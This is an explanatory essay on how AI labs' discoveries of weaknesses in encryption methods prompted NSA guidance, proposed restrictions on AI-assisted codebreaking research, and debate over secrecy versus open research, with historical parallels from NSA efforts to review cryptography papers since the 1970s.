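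CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why a result can be important in theory and harmless in practice. Let n be the size of each structured piece of a key. If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². The new attack belongs to a class in which the number of steps grows much more slowly. In the simplest case, n raised to the power log₂ n, the same doubling raises it only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. But the simplest case leaves out enormous multipliers in the exponent, and with those included, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML‑KEM and ML‑DSA. The two standards also increase security by adding more pieces while n stays at 256, so the attack's advantage at large n doesn't apply directly to them.

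CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether improvements will reduce the resources needed to break the standards. It recommends continuing the switch to them, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources. It also advises users to choose the highest security level they can and to design systems so that methods can be replaced quickly. NIST (2026) also assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the work only slightly weakens the mathematics behind the two standards. Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

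HAWK shows that a method can survive years of review and then fail in a few days. Bruce Schneier was surprised that the NSA wanted such a fast switch to post-quantum methods, since they are all relatively new (Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). One safeguard, which CIRG encourages, is to combine methods that rely on different mathematics, so that a spy who recorded the clinic's message would have to break each of them to read it.

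### The unpublished findings

Much less is known about the weaknesses in methods now in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had found these weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The companies didn't name the methods or say how much easier an attack had become.

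Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed and went further than the companies, warning people about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). His warning may describe the findings, or it may just be cautious advice, since the post-quantum standards replace both methods anyway. Two anonymous sources told the Financial Times that the findings did not compromise RSA‑2048 (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several methods that are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, but it had never approved those methods for national security systems, so their presence on the list doesn't show that anyone has weakened them.

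VandeHei reported, without naming sources, that the companies have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. If that is right, the findings probably describe a faster method that still needs a great deal of computing power. That would fit the agencies' assessment that there is no "immediate and widespread threat", which does not rule out a narrow threat from an attacker with a huge budget.

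The best confirmation from outside the companies and the US government comes from Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's NCSC, which the NSA had briefed. He said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" but saw no immediate threat (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). No one has published an assessment comparable to CIRG's assessment of the lattice papers, and independent cryptographers can't produce one while the companies keep their methods secret.

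### From private warnings to a public statement

The earlier part of this history, before official statements began in December, rests almost entirely on unnamed sources. Reuters spoke to two of them for the story in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), and the New York Times and The Information had their own unnamed sources.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Basis |
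|---|---|---|
| Since the summer | Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google tell the NSA and CAISI that they are progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption | VandeHei, without named sources |
| October | Anthropic puts its AI research on cryptography on hold | One anonymous source, in Geo News |
| November | Google's research nearly stops | Anonymous sources, in Geo News |
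| Mid-November | OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, tells staff not to use its AI on mathematics that could break encryption | The Information, relayed by Faisal |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes its lattice papers | Public papers |
| 2 December | The NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office announce that companies have disclosed discoveries, and the NSA issues guidance | Official statements |
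| 3 December | The New York Times reports that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for a pause | Anonymous sources, relayed by Faisal |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found the weaknesses | Joint statement |
| 8 December | The NSA denies that it is slowing technology | Official statement |

The accounts of the pauses agree fairly well, though the same people may have talked to several reporters. VandeHei wasn't sure all the companies had complied, but Reuters' sources said all three had. Anthropic published its lattice papers weeks after its reported pause began. It may have finished the work earlier, or the pause may have covered only encryption methods in use. Chen reportedly warned OpenAI's staff that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", which suggests the company had its own reasons to stop.

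Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. The statement did not mention a pause. The companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they are adding safeguards to stop commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

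According to VandeHei, the NSA went public sooner than the companies had expected, and all three were pleased. The announcement by NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office doesn't name a company or a method. Technology companies endorsed it the same day, but Reviery's *One December week of post-quantum statements, and what they leave out* (2026) points out that their statement is two sentences long and contains no date or algorithm. Reviery counts nine companies, while other reports list eight, leaving out Meta.

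Although the warning was vague, it had large effects. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures to prove ownership, fell below $52,000. Google and Mozilla sped up their plans, and Cloudflare promised to move all its products and internal systems by 2027. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, argued that people were panicking because they lacked solid information, and that panic makes a major upgrade more expensive (Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). A hospital's technicians can't tell from the NSA's announcement whether this month they should replace the encryption on their connections or the signatures on their software.

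### The restrictions the NSA is said to be considering

Reuters' two sources described three possible rules, which the NSA has shared with AI companies:

- People in the AI industry would need a US government security clearance to do sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding from AI-assisted codebreaking.
- AI companies would limit commercial users' ability to search for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

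Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or who would enforce them. The New York Times reported a related request that the companies limit further research to a small team working closely with the NSA.

A clearance rule would affect AI companies' foreign researchers most. The companies would have to seek exemptions or limit the work to American staff. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research if the government classified it. The government often requires clearances for work on its own secret projects, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

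The first-look rule would help the NSA warn allies early, as it did with Britain. But breaking other countries' encryption is a large part of the NSA's job, so it would also learn of each weakness while everyone else was still exposed. The 2017 rules on keeping software flaws secret are a poor fit here because they are based on the assumption that a maker can patch the flaw, and no single company makes RSA. A simple remedy would be to give the findings at the same time to NIST, which sets the civilian standards and doesn't spy on anyone. Soghoian also thinks NIST, not the NSA, should speak for the government on encryption.

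Limits on commercial users would also hinder legitimate research, such as a graduate student's tests of a new signature method. Anthropic and OpenAI are already adding such limits, so the student may have to apply for special access or use a Chinese open-weight model.

### Secrecy for the findings, or a halt to the research?

The case for controlling access to this research is serious. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that codebreaking research was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Replacing encryption takes years, and early publication would let attackers exploit a weakness for most of that time.

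Some intelligence officials reportedly also fear that China could steal the work, which seems more plausible than the theft of a model. A model's weights are very large files, but a new mathematical method might fit on a few pages, and a good mathematician could memorize the main idea. Officials might be reluctant to rely on the companies' security, given that outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor and researchers got into Anthropic's business systems.

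Industry figures and independent experts respond that controls on research would themselves harm national security, according to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026). Soghoian expects foreign AI companies to do whatever research Americans can't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind. UK AISI measured a longer lag in hacking, four to seven months, and nobody has published a comparable figure for codebreaking. Even with a seven-month lag, a rival would have an equally good model well before most organisations finish replacing their encryption.

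Anthropic and OpenAI made a milder version of the same objection in their joint statement. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They also wrote that American laboratories "are not the only research labs". Their position differs slightly from Altman's, although OpenAI signed the statement a day before the podcast came out.

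Much of the disagreement goes away if keeping a finding secret is treated separately from banning further research. Keeping the details of an attack secret for a year or two could protect hospitals while they switch to new encryption, even if a rival eventually finds the attack too. Stopping the research is harder to defend, because the same research tests the replacements. Before the world moves its encryption to lattices, people would like to know whether a good AI model can break lattice-based systems, and Anthropic's November papers are some of the best evidence available. CIRG asked AI laboratories to share even their failures, including which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each attempt, and a laboratory that has paused its research can't supply that information.

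On 8 December the NSA said that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that it was working with the companies while "advancing research that improves national security" (The Straits Times). The agency could believe this and still have asked for a pause in one field. According to the New York Times, it has spent recent months running its own AI-driven tests of cryptographic standards and has not shared the results. If so, the NSA is continuing its research on breaking encryption while the companies wait.

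### The NSA's earlier attempt to review research

The NSA has tried something similar before. Until the 1970s it had little competition in American cryptography. Then academics published the first public-key methods, including RSA. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, had tried to patent. It withdrew the order after protests. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wanted an arrangement that universities would accept.

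The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a group to discuss the problem in 1980. A year later the group recommended that researchers voluntarily send their cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse and publish anyway. Davida was a member of the group and dissented in *The Case Against Restraints on Non-Governmental Research in Cryptography* (1981). Some researchers sent in their papers and others ignored the scheme, which faded during the 1980s while open research kept growing.

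Two later cases resemble the current dispute more closely. In January 1987 the US government put a secrecy order on work by Adi Shamir, one of RSA's inventors, and two colleagues in Israel. They weren't American and had already presented the work abroad. The government withdrew the order within days, but Shamir had briefly been under the kind of US restriction that some foreign cryptographers now fear. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed, but a reviewer gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who put it online.

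In the 1990s the government turned to controlling the use and export of encryption programs, but that also failed in the end. Reuters noted that the rules now under discussion would be the strictest since then.

The NSA has some advantages it lacked in 1980, when it had to persuade scattered academics whose universities valued publication. Now it can talk to three companies that own the strongest American models, and all of them saw the Commerce Department force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. There is also more reason for secrecy, because publishing an attack on a method that hospitals still use would help attackers first. Many of the papers that worried the NSA around 1980 mainly helped defenders, since they described better ways to protect data.

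But researchers in other countries were free to ignore the NSA's scheme in 1980, and they still are. Because the scheme was voluntary, American authors were also free to do their research and publish it. Under a clearance rule, an Anthropic cryptographer without a clearance might have to stop the research before there was anything to publish.
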